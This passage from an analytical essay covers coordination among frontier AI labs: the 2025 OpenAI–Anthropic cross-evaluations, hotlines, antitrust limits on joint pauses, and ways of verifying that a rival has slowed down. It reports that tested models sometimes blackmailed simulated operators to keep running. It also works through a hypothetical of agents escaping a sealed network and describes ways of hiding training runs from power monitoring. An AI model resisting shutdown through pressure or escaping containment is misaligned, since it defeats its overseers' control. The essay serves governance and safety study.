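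A lab gives up very little by telling rivals about a new way around safeguards, since the same method may work on its own models and everyone is better off fixing it. Telling them about a dangerous capability is harder because it also reveals how good the lab's best model is. Labs therefore have the least commercial reason to share information about dangerous capabilities, which would matter most in a capability race.

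There is little public evidence about how often members use the agreement, so it is hard to tell whether it has made them trust each other more. Members also can't share what they don't know, as OpenAI's leaders found in the July 2026 breach. Three of the Forum's founders spent the summer planning a second body, presumably because they thought the Forum was not enough. 李 describes the new body as having more power to act and a direct part in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new body would be enough either, and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating institutions.

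### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run properly. They published their results together on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help people do harm, resist being shut down or undermine human oversight. It concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because they often gave detailed help with simulated requests about drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to keep themselves running.

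In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, and slightly better at it than o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether they made up facts, they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, which prevented many false statements but made them less useful.

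The two companies mainly exchanged information, but each also made a small concession by loosening its safeguards for a competitor and letting that competitor publish its findings. Some of the results are believable because they hurt the company that published them. For example, Anthropic wrote that o3 might be better behaved than Claude, which it had no commercial reason to say.

It is much less clear that the exercise reduced distrust. On 1 August, after the testing and before publication, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The exercise did not prevent a commercial quarrel, though it is encouraging that the safety work survived. The following March, Amodei's memo expressing disdain for Altman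 leaked.

The tests also covered only models that anyone could already pay to use. A rival deciding whether to slow down would mostly want to know about unreleased models, like the research model behind the July 2026 breach. The exercise would be a much better precedent for a slowdown if the labs repeated it on models still in training, but each lab would then be showing a competitor its next product.

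### Hotlines between governments

In 1962 even an ambassador's messages could be slow to arrive. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and Dobrynin later recalled that they "could only pray" he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, uses this story to explain why Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the following year.

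The hotline of 1963 was a pair of teleprinters. Leaders sent written messages in their own languages, which gave the other side time to translate them carefully. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why the planes were in the air, which removed a possible reason for alarm without conceding anything.

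A hotline would have saved hours in October 1962, but Kennedy would still have had to decide whether to believe the messages. Khrushchev could have sent his false assurances by teleprinter as easily as he sent them through Bolshakov. Ruhl also warns that the benefits of hotlines are hard to measure, since most of the messages are classified and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without one.

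In 1971 the two governments also agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and about some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests that the United States and China could sign a similar agreement on AI, which might include notice of major training runs. That would suit the labs' problem better than a hotline would, because wrong guesses about rivals are one reason labs keep racing. A lab that heard about a rival's training run in advance would not have to guess, although it would also learn exactly when it was falling behind.

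The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. The military link seems to have carried at least one private promise. In 2020 American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of time if the United States were going to attack. When a book revealed this in 2021, the domestic backlash was considerable, and Republican politicians called for his dismissal, even though he had offered only a warning.

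The bigger problem with these lines is that China often does not answer. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh note that China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the military link also require 48 hours' notice, which would be a long wait if AI agents were breaking into another country's systems.

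Karson and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, propose a separate line for AI incidents. Civilian agencies would run it, probably the State Department and CAISI on the American side and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side. They would use it routinely so that somebody would answer in an emergency. It would carry technical facts about accidents, stolen models and out-of-control AI systems, but no accusations of blame. Sending information would be voluntary, and using the line would not commit either government to act.

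The two governments have announced something similar. After Trump visited Beijing earlier in 2026, China's foreign ministry said that they would set up a dialogue on AI, and Bessent expected talks on keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists to begin within four to eight weeks. After another summit, in September, the American government announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. By early December, neither government was known to have used the channel. If it works, it could help in the situation that worried Zilan Qian, where one country's AI agents attack the other without anyone having ordered it, but it would not slow any lab down.

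### A private warning, worked through

Suppose Lab A is testing an unreleased model. In 3 of 40 test runs, agents built on the model escape a sealed network and leave instructions that help later agents do the same. The lab shuts everything down and finds no sign that any agents are still running. Other labs are probably a few months from training a similar model. Lab A decides to warn Lab B privately.

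The warning would need to cover roughly the following:

| What the notice contains | How it could reassure Lab B | How it could spur Lab B on |
|---|---|---|
| The name and direct number of an executive who can speak for Lab A | Shows that the warning is official | Hardly at all |
| What the agents did, how often, with which tools and safeguards | Shows that Lab A is being candid | Shows how capable Lab A's model is |
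| What Lab A does not know, such as whether any agents remain at large | Makes the rest more believable | Suggests that Lab A is in trouble and could be overtaken |
| A test that Lab B can run on its own models | Lets Lab B check part of the story | Could serve as a target to train toward |
| What Lab A has stopped, and until when | Makes it safer for Lab B to stop too | Tells Lab B how long it has to catch up |
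| What Lab A wants back, and by what date | Makes silence easier to interpret | Might look like an attempt to slow Lab B down |
| Who else has been told | Shows whether other labs may also pause | Might make Lab B feel late to the news |

Lab A should leave out how it trained the model, how much computing power it used and exactly how the agents got out. Lab B doesn't need these details to check its own systems, and could use them to build the same thing.

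Existing templates would only partly help. Karson and Koh recommend borrowing from several databases and reporting frameworks for AI incidents, but they define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Lab A has contained its problem, so it might have nothing to report under that definition, even though a warning would be most useful now, before Lab B trains its own version.

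The same notice could lead Lab B either to delay its next model or to go ahead, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A month's delay is long enough for Lab B to find and fix a problem of this kind. Lab B loses 1 by delaying if Lab A is also pausing, and 3 if Lab A is still going. If Lab B goes ahead and its model has the problem, it loses 10.

- Before the warning, Lab B sees a 5% chance of the problem. Going ahead has an expected cost of 0.5, so Lab B would not delay even if it were certain that Lab A had paused.
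- After the warning, Lab B raises the chance to 20%, and going ahead has an expected cost of 2. If p is the chance that Lab A is really pausing, delaying costs 3 − 2p on average. That is less than 2 when p is above 50%.
- But the warning also reveals that Lab A's model is stronger than Lab B had thought. Suppose that falling further behind now looks worse, and delaying alone costs 6 instead of 3. The average cost of delaying becomes 6 − 5p, and p has to be above 80%.

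The frightening part of the message therefore gives Lab B both a reason to be careful and a reason to hurry. Whether Lab B slows down depends largely on the table's row about what Lab A has stopped, because that is the part of the message that could raise p.

This is a problem for channels that carry only technical facts, like the one Karson and Koh propose. They have good reason to exclude commitments, since governments will more readily agree to a channel that doesn't bind them to anything. But a lab that used such a channel would send its rival alarming facts without the promise that would make them less alarming. Between labs, that promise is also the part most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

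Lab B might suspect that Lab A made up the story to slow it down, but it can check part of the story by running the test that Lab A supplied on its own model. If the model fails, Lab B has good reason to delay, whatever Lab A's motives are. Lab B learns much less from a pass, because Lab A might be lying or might just be ahead. Lab B also can't use tests of its own models to find out whether Lab A has paused.

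A written warning would also give Lab B a document that could embarrass Lab A, the kind of document Robert Kennedy refused to leave with the Soviets. That risk makes the warning easier to believe, for the reason Yarhi-Milo gives about secret reassurance. But Lab B could also leak the warning to hurt a competitor, and a lab that expected a leak would not send one. Lab B's best reason to keep the warning secret is that it may have the next accident and need the same confidentiality.

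Speed would matter too, and the longest delay may occur inside Lab A. If OpenAI's leaders had understood what one of their teams noticed in late May 2026, they could have warned rivals roughly eight weeks before the company's public disclosure.

If Lab B were Chinese, the message would probably have to go through two governments. Lab A would tell CAISI, the State Department would tell the foreign ministry in Beijing, and officials there would decide whether to tell the company. In October 1962 a single office in Moscow held up Feklisov's report for hours.

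## How antitrust law treats private agreements between labs

Kennedy broke no law when he secretly promised to remove the Jupiters, because governments may bargain with each other in private. But if the heads of two rival AI labs secretly agreed to hold back their best models for six months, they might be committing a crime.

American antitrust law assumes that customers are better off when competitors decide separately what to build and when to sell it. This is a problem for a private warning like Lab A's, because a prosecutor would look first at the lines about what Lab A has stopped and what it wants in return.

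### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some agreements are per se illegal, which means courts condemn them without asking whether the parties had good reasons. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause could too, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

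A court would probably apply the per se rule to a pause agreement between labs, but this isn't certain. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to limits on televised college football, because sports teams have to agree on some things to have a product at all. It still struck the limits down under the rule of reason. Labs would struggle to make the same argument, because they already sell models without agreeing with each other. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and they have never seen a pause that starts when an AI model fails a safety test.

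The agreement itself is the offense, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone carried it out. An oral understanding counts as much as a signed contract, so Robert Kennedy's method of making the key promise orally would make a deal between labs harder to prove but no more legal. A lab that watches its rivals and separately decides to slow down has not made an agreement. Felstead notes that the courts have rejected the view that such tacit coordination violates Section 1.

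The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission can bring civil ones. In criminal cases, courts can fine a company up to $100 million and imprison an individual for up to ten years, though prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. A sympathetic president therefore could not protect the labs just by telling federal prosecutors not to charge them.

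### The engineers' safety defense

The labs' most natural defense would be that they slowed down to keep people safe. The Supreme Court rejected a defense of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead engineers to do inferior work that endangered the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" without examining whether it was true, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

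Under American antitrust law, competitors generally cannot justify an agreement by saying that competition itself is the danger. This is a problem for the argument from 1962, which starts from the claim that rivalry pushes each side into dangerous actions. One antitrust expert who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably stops even the antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The expert also worries that if safety could justify less competition, other social goals would soon be used the same way.

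Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from a lab. I would not put much weight on the second point, since an unsafe bridge also mostly endangers people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the danger is a better argument. Labs could also argue that safety is part of quality, since customers prefer AI agents that do not break out and attack other companies. That argument would help them defend a shared safety test more than an agreement to build nothing for six months.

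### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
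4. The developer finds out what went wrong and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

Developers would also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already on sale. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for a pause because pausing is so intrusive, but they leave open where to set it and how similar two models must be. Labs could argue at length about what counts as "similar", as the negotiators of 1962 did about what counted as "offensive".

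The legal risk depends on who makes the labs stop. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which Felstead assesses in turn.

| Version | Who checks and enforces it | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs themselves, through a contract with penalties | High, and possibly per se illegal |
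| Mutual auditor | One auditor, which has a contract with each lab | In between, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Required pausing | A regulator | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a lab under commercial pressure can ignore it. They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it seems useful and achievable. They think separate contracts with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would avoid the antitrust problem, but they stress that they are not antitrust experts.

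Felstead is less comfortable with the auditor. Lab B would have to stop work if Lab A's model failed a test, so one company's failure would reduce another's output even if the two never signed an agreement with each other. The labs' best argument would be that the auditor was independent and applied objective tests that left it no discretion. Alaga and Schuett themselves point out, discussing a version with several auditors, that a lab running behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from using each other's promises this way.

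Felstead also examines OpenAI's public charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks such an agreement could violate Section 1.

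### Why a good pause makes good evidence

Felstead's central point is that the features that would make a pause work also help prove that the labs agreed to it. Four of them matter most:

- **Commitment** lets each lab count on the other to stop. It is also the agreement that a plaintiff has to prove.
- **Notice** tells a lab when to stop. The messages would show that its decision depended on its rival's.
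- **Verification** shows each lab that the other has kept its word, and leaves records of what they had promised.
- **Penalties** discourage cheating. They also show that the labs considered themselves bound.

Robert Kennedy faced a milder version of this problem when he gave back Khrushchev's letter. A lab's promise would be harder to hide, because a court can order a company to hand over its messages and make its engineers testify under oath. More people would also have reason to suspect a secret agreement. Nine Americans knew about the promise on Turkey, but many engineers would notice a halted training run and wonder why it had stopped.

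Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement violated antitrust law, labs might be unable to enforce its penalties. They would then have to rely on reputation or the threat of exposure.

The threat of exposure would affect an illegal deal between labs differently than it affected the secret deal of 1962. Yarhi-Milo argues that a secret promise gains credibility because the rival could embarrass the leader who made it by revealing it. Two labs with an illegal deal could also expose each other, but the one that did so would be confessing to its own part. The Justice Department encourages confession by offering immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member that reports the cartel and cooperates. A lab that cheated would risk being reported, which might help keep both honest. But a lab that had kept its word might also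 confess because it feared that its rival was about to. The policy is meant to break up cartels, but it could also break up a well-meant pause.

Antitrust law can also give labs a bad reason to prefer secrecy. In the earlier example with no audience cost, an open deal was worth 7 to the leader and a secret one was worth 6. Now suppose the deal is illegal and a lab loses another 10 if anyone finds out. Everyone knows about an open deal, so it is worth 7 − 10 = −3. With a 20% chance of a leak, the secret deal is worth 7 − 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 4. The lab would then rather make the deal in secret, although the public would not have minded it. The secret deal stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches about 47%. In practice that chance is probably well above 20%, given subpoenas and the reward for confessing.

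### The lawsuit of September 2026

Labs can be sued under antitrust law without making a secret deal. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they hope to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

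The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day, 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded favorably within hours. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among the main rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. That wording is close to Altman's, who wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

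The case looks rather weak on the evidence reported so far. Four executives said publicly that the industry should slow down, but none of them promised the others a particular delay. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work, but at different times and for different reasons. The subscribers would also struggle to show what they lost, because both labs released stronger models that autumn.

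The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them all to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. Each distributor could see that the others had received the letter, and they largely went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer a conspiracy, even without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another. Amodei's essay was also an invitation, and each rival could see that the others were reading it. The labs' lawyers would presumably reply that Amodei was asking for government help and that his rivals did not all do what he proposed.

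There was no sign of a ruling by early December. If a judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiffs could ask for the labs' internal messages about the summer's private talks on a standards body, even if the labs never agreed to slow down. Felstead warned in June that the prospect of years of litigation would discourage labs from cooperating even on projects that a court might eventually approve.

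### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. They may have had different kinds of agreement in mind. Labs can probably agree on how to test a model without special permission, but agreeing on how fast to build the next one is legally much riskier.

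The Trump administration's first response was discouraging. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

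In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This request went well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. The separate proposal from Senators Banks and Schiff covers sharing information about threats, so it would not legalize a joint delay.

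Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect today's leaders from challengers. But it is a much better argument against a broad exemption than against letting one lab warn another that its agents have escaped. A waiver from regulators would also have given the labs only limited protection. The FTC and Justice Department can decide not to sue, but only Congress can stop private plaintiffs from suing under federal law.

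The experts who answered the Chamber's question mostly opposed an exemption too, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another said the major AI developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the government should regulate AI directly. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers anonymously and did not say how many people gave each one.

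Others object less to a slowdown than to the labs arranging it among themselves. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. His clients do not object to the labs asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption. Alaga and Schuett, who want labs to be able to pause together, also worry that the public would have little or no assurance that anyone was enforcing a private agreement. They think democratic institutions should be involved if the danger is serious.

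This objection somewhat weakens the comparison with Kennedy. He deceived voters about Turkey, but they had at least elected him to deal with the Soviet Union, whereas nobody elected the heads of the labs to decide how fast the world should get more powerful AI. But the objection also applies to their decisions to speed up, which antitrust law lets each of them make alone.

### Lawful ways to cooperate, and how private they are

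The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The main routes differ in how much they could slow the labs down and how much the labs could keep secret.

| Route | Could it slow development? | What could stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts alone | Yes, if others choose to follow | A lab's own plans, provided it does not trade promises about them |
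| Standards body | Somewhat, through common tests before release | Test results and details of incidents |
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department accepts the plan | Some sensitive supporting documents |
| New agency guidance | Perhaps, depending on what it allows | Conversations that follow the guidance |
| Statutory duty to pause | Yes | Technical details given to a regulator |

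Acting alone is the safest course, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. But a lab that openly invites its rivals to follow takes some risk. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, after its chief executive suggested on a call with investors how the company and its only rival could end a price war. The FTC could object even if the rival didn't accept. A lab is safer explaining why it has slowed down than telling competitors what it will do if they slow down too.

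The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could help a standards body such as the one that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been discussing. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards work, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The government publishes the participants' names and a general description of their work, but the technical details can remain confidential. The law would probably cover joint safety tests. Felstead thinks it might not cover a development pause, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict how participants market or provide their products. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

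A business review letter lets companies ask the Justice Department about a plan before they carry it out. The department can say that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it will not state its intentions. Even a favorable answer describes only the department's present view, and does not stop a state or a subscriber from suing. Felstead wrote in 2025 that labs seemed not to have used the procedure, perhaps because they feared that a vague answer would leave them worse off. The procedure would suit a shared testing program well, but not a secret promise, because the request and the reply normally become public.

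**New guidance** could help more companies at once. The FTC and the Justice Department had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. Those guidelines included "safety zones", one of which covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, so they would have been little use to the leading AI labs. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They accepted comments until 21 May, according to *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026), and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, submitted one asking for guidance on AI safety. Experts were still asking for guidance in November, which suggests the agencies had not yet provided what the labs needed.

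Antitrust guidance from the government might let labs hold confidential safety conversations without asking permission each time. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could change it.

Felstead calls a statutory duty to stop at a dangerous threshold the cleanest solution, and also the least likely to be adopted soon. Labs that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring. Labs could also campaign together for such a law, because American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government. The rule would be public, but a regulator could keep the details of a failed test confidential while warning other labs.

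Congress could also protect warnings between labs without requiring pauses. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, and Felstead describes a draft bill that would extend this protection to information about the risks of frontier models. Alternatively, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and companies that follow such an agreement get a defense against antitrust claims. This might be the closest legal equivalent to a negotiated bargain between labs, but the government would have to take part in it.

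None of these routes lets two labs hide from the government a mutual promise to slow down. The routes offer the most privacy for technical information, which is what Lab A most needs to keep out of the newspapers. Lab A's lawyers would probably let it tell Lab B how its agents escaped and how to test for the same problem. They would be much more reluctant to let it say privately when work will resume, since competitors can use each other's future plans to coordinate, and they would almost certainly remove any mention of what Lab A wants in return.

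Lab A could instead publicly announce its pause as its own decision and send only the technical details privately. Lab B would still get the reassurance it needs, and Lab A could honestly say it had not asked for anything.

### What a listed company has to tell investors

A lab also cannot safely hide a deal from investors. Anthropic filed *Anthropic's Form S-1 Registration Statement (2026)* on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

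A listed company can usually keep its training schedule private, and a short delay may not matter enough to investors to require disclosure. But the company must not mislead investors about anything important, even with half-truths. It must also report some major contracts outside its ordinary business within four business days. An unenforceable promise between chief executives might escape that rule, but the company would still have to be careful about what it said about its plans.

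Anthropic would have to be especially careful with a secret agreement. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company tells investors that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, it will pace its development only if the whole industry does. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. If Anthropic had secretly promised a competitor to delay work on self-improving AI, statements like these could mislead shareholders. Employees of either lab who knew about the promise could also face legal trouble if they traded Anthropic's shares. Anthropic avoided most of these problems by announcing its own six-week delay.

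### Competition law in the European Union

Moving the talks to Brussels would not help, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions limits on "technical development". It also covers looser coordination without a contract. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings progress or other benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. A safety standard might qualify for this exception more easily than a general slowdown. Felstead also mentions the EU's exemption for joint research, but that exemption does not give companies a general right to agree to produce less.

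The European Commission has punished competitors for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three had not fixed car prices. Daimler paid no fine because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

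## How a lab could check a rival's private promise

If two labs found a lawful way to promise each other a slowdown, each would still need to check whether the other was keeping its promise. Kennedy and Khrushchev could count missiles from the air and on the decks of ships. A lab would break its promise using computer chips in a closed building, which would look the same from the air whether or not the chips were training a forbidden model.

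### What a rival would need to see

How hard a promise is to check depends on what the lab has promised to limit.

| What the lab limits | What would show whether it kept its word | What outsiders can already see |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | A count of every chip it owns or rents | Data centers and their power supply, but not who is renting the chips |
| Large training runs | What the chips are doing | Very little, unless somebody meters the electricity closely |
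| Automated research | What staff and AI agents ask the lab's models to do | Almost nothing |
| Use of unreleased models | Which models exist and who can use them | Nothing until a launch or a leak |

Chips are the closest thing a lab has to missiles, because they are physical and expensive and fill large buildings. But a lab that slows down keeps using its chips to serve customers, run safety tests and train smaller models. A rival who counted the chips would learn how fast the lab could go, but couldn't tell from the count whether it had slowed down.

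The delays Anthropic announced in November mostly concern the lower rows of the table, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing them. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping a lab build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. One of the most useful dates for judging Anthropic's pace turned out to be the day a model became available to most of its employees, which nobody could have learned from watching product launches.

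### Technical methods and their gaps

Most recent proposals for verifying AI development have treaties between governments in mind, but labs could in principle use the same tools.

The simplest tool is an electricity meter. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips answering customers' questions have no such shared rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows the rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data with at least two meter readings a second, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as ordinary use, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

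They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle wildly. At its strongest, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, hiding the rhythm this way also took 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. Real data centers may be messier than simulated ones, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants a check that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

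A meter would suit a promise to do no large-scale training at a particular site. It would be much less useful for checking a promise to delay one run, because the lab would go on training other models, and the meter would pick up their rhythm too. Many proposed treaties therefore limit the size of a run, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give figures. Those four would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. One would regulate clusters as small as sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. Two labs could pick a limit to suit themselves, but either might then try to stay under it by splitting the training of one model across several sites, which could make each site look harmless on its own. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026)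 examines this kind of training.

Another approach is to record everything that goes into and comes out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing this data to fingerprints, short codes that no longer match if someone alters the data afterward. An inspector could use them to check that the records a lab later produced were genuine. Someone would still have to decide whether the recorded work was allowed, and the method does not cover computers that the lab never declared.

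Automated research is harder to check, because the forbidden activity may consist of an AI model reading, writing and running small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code and data for training on monitored clusters. Programs would also scan everything people ask the lab's models, and the models' answers, for restricted research. A lab could cheat by doing the restricted research on a small secret cluster and using a monitored one only for the final, large training run. Inspectors would then have to recognize an unfamiliar method when they read the code. The inspections would also reveal nearly everything the lab knew.

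Chips could also supply evidence of what a rival is running, and cloud companies already sell computing on chips that can do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this technology still falls well short of resisting a government with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing. It also describes a more drastic design, in which a large training run cannot begin until every party has approved it cryptographically. Two labs that used this design would have less need to catch each other cheating, but each could veto the other's next product.

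All these methods work best on computers the inspector knows about. Secret clusters are probably a smaller problem between American labs than between governments, since a lab's chip suppliers, landlords and electricity companies know roughly what it has. But these companies have no reason to tell a competitor, and a lab can also rent chips in somebody else's building.

### An assessor who passes on only a verdict

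The most informative checks would require a lab to reveal its code, data and unreleased models. A lab would be very unlikely to show these to a competitor, but it might show them to an outside assessor, who would study them and tell the rival only whether the lab had kept its promise.

The value of such a verdict depends mainly on how often the assessor would miss cheating. Suppose Lab B sees a 60% chance that Lab A is keeping its word. If Lab A is, the assessor will say so 95% of the time. If Lab A is cheating, the assessor will still say it is keeping its word 20% of the time. After a favorable verdict, Lab B should put the chance that Lab A is keeping its word at 0.57/(0.57 + 0.08), or about 88%. If the assessor misses half of all cheating, that chance falls to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.20), or about 74%. In the earlier example of a private warning, Lab B would delay its own model only if it was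 more than 80% sure that Lab A had really paused, so a favorable verdict could persuade it only if it came from the better assessor.

An assessor can also serve several labs at once. If each of five labs inspected the other four, they would need twenty inspections, but a common assessor would need only five. METR has come close to this role. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR was assessing the danger from misaligned AI agents inside the labs, not checking a promise, but it learned things about each lab that the other three did not know.

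An organization with that much confidential access is an obvious target for thieves. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The assessor would also have to know what the labs had promised each other, so more people would know the secret. Sharing an auditor also creates the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

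### Embedded evaluators so far

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step" in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check whether a lab followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

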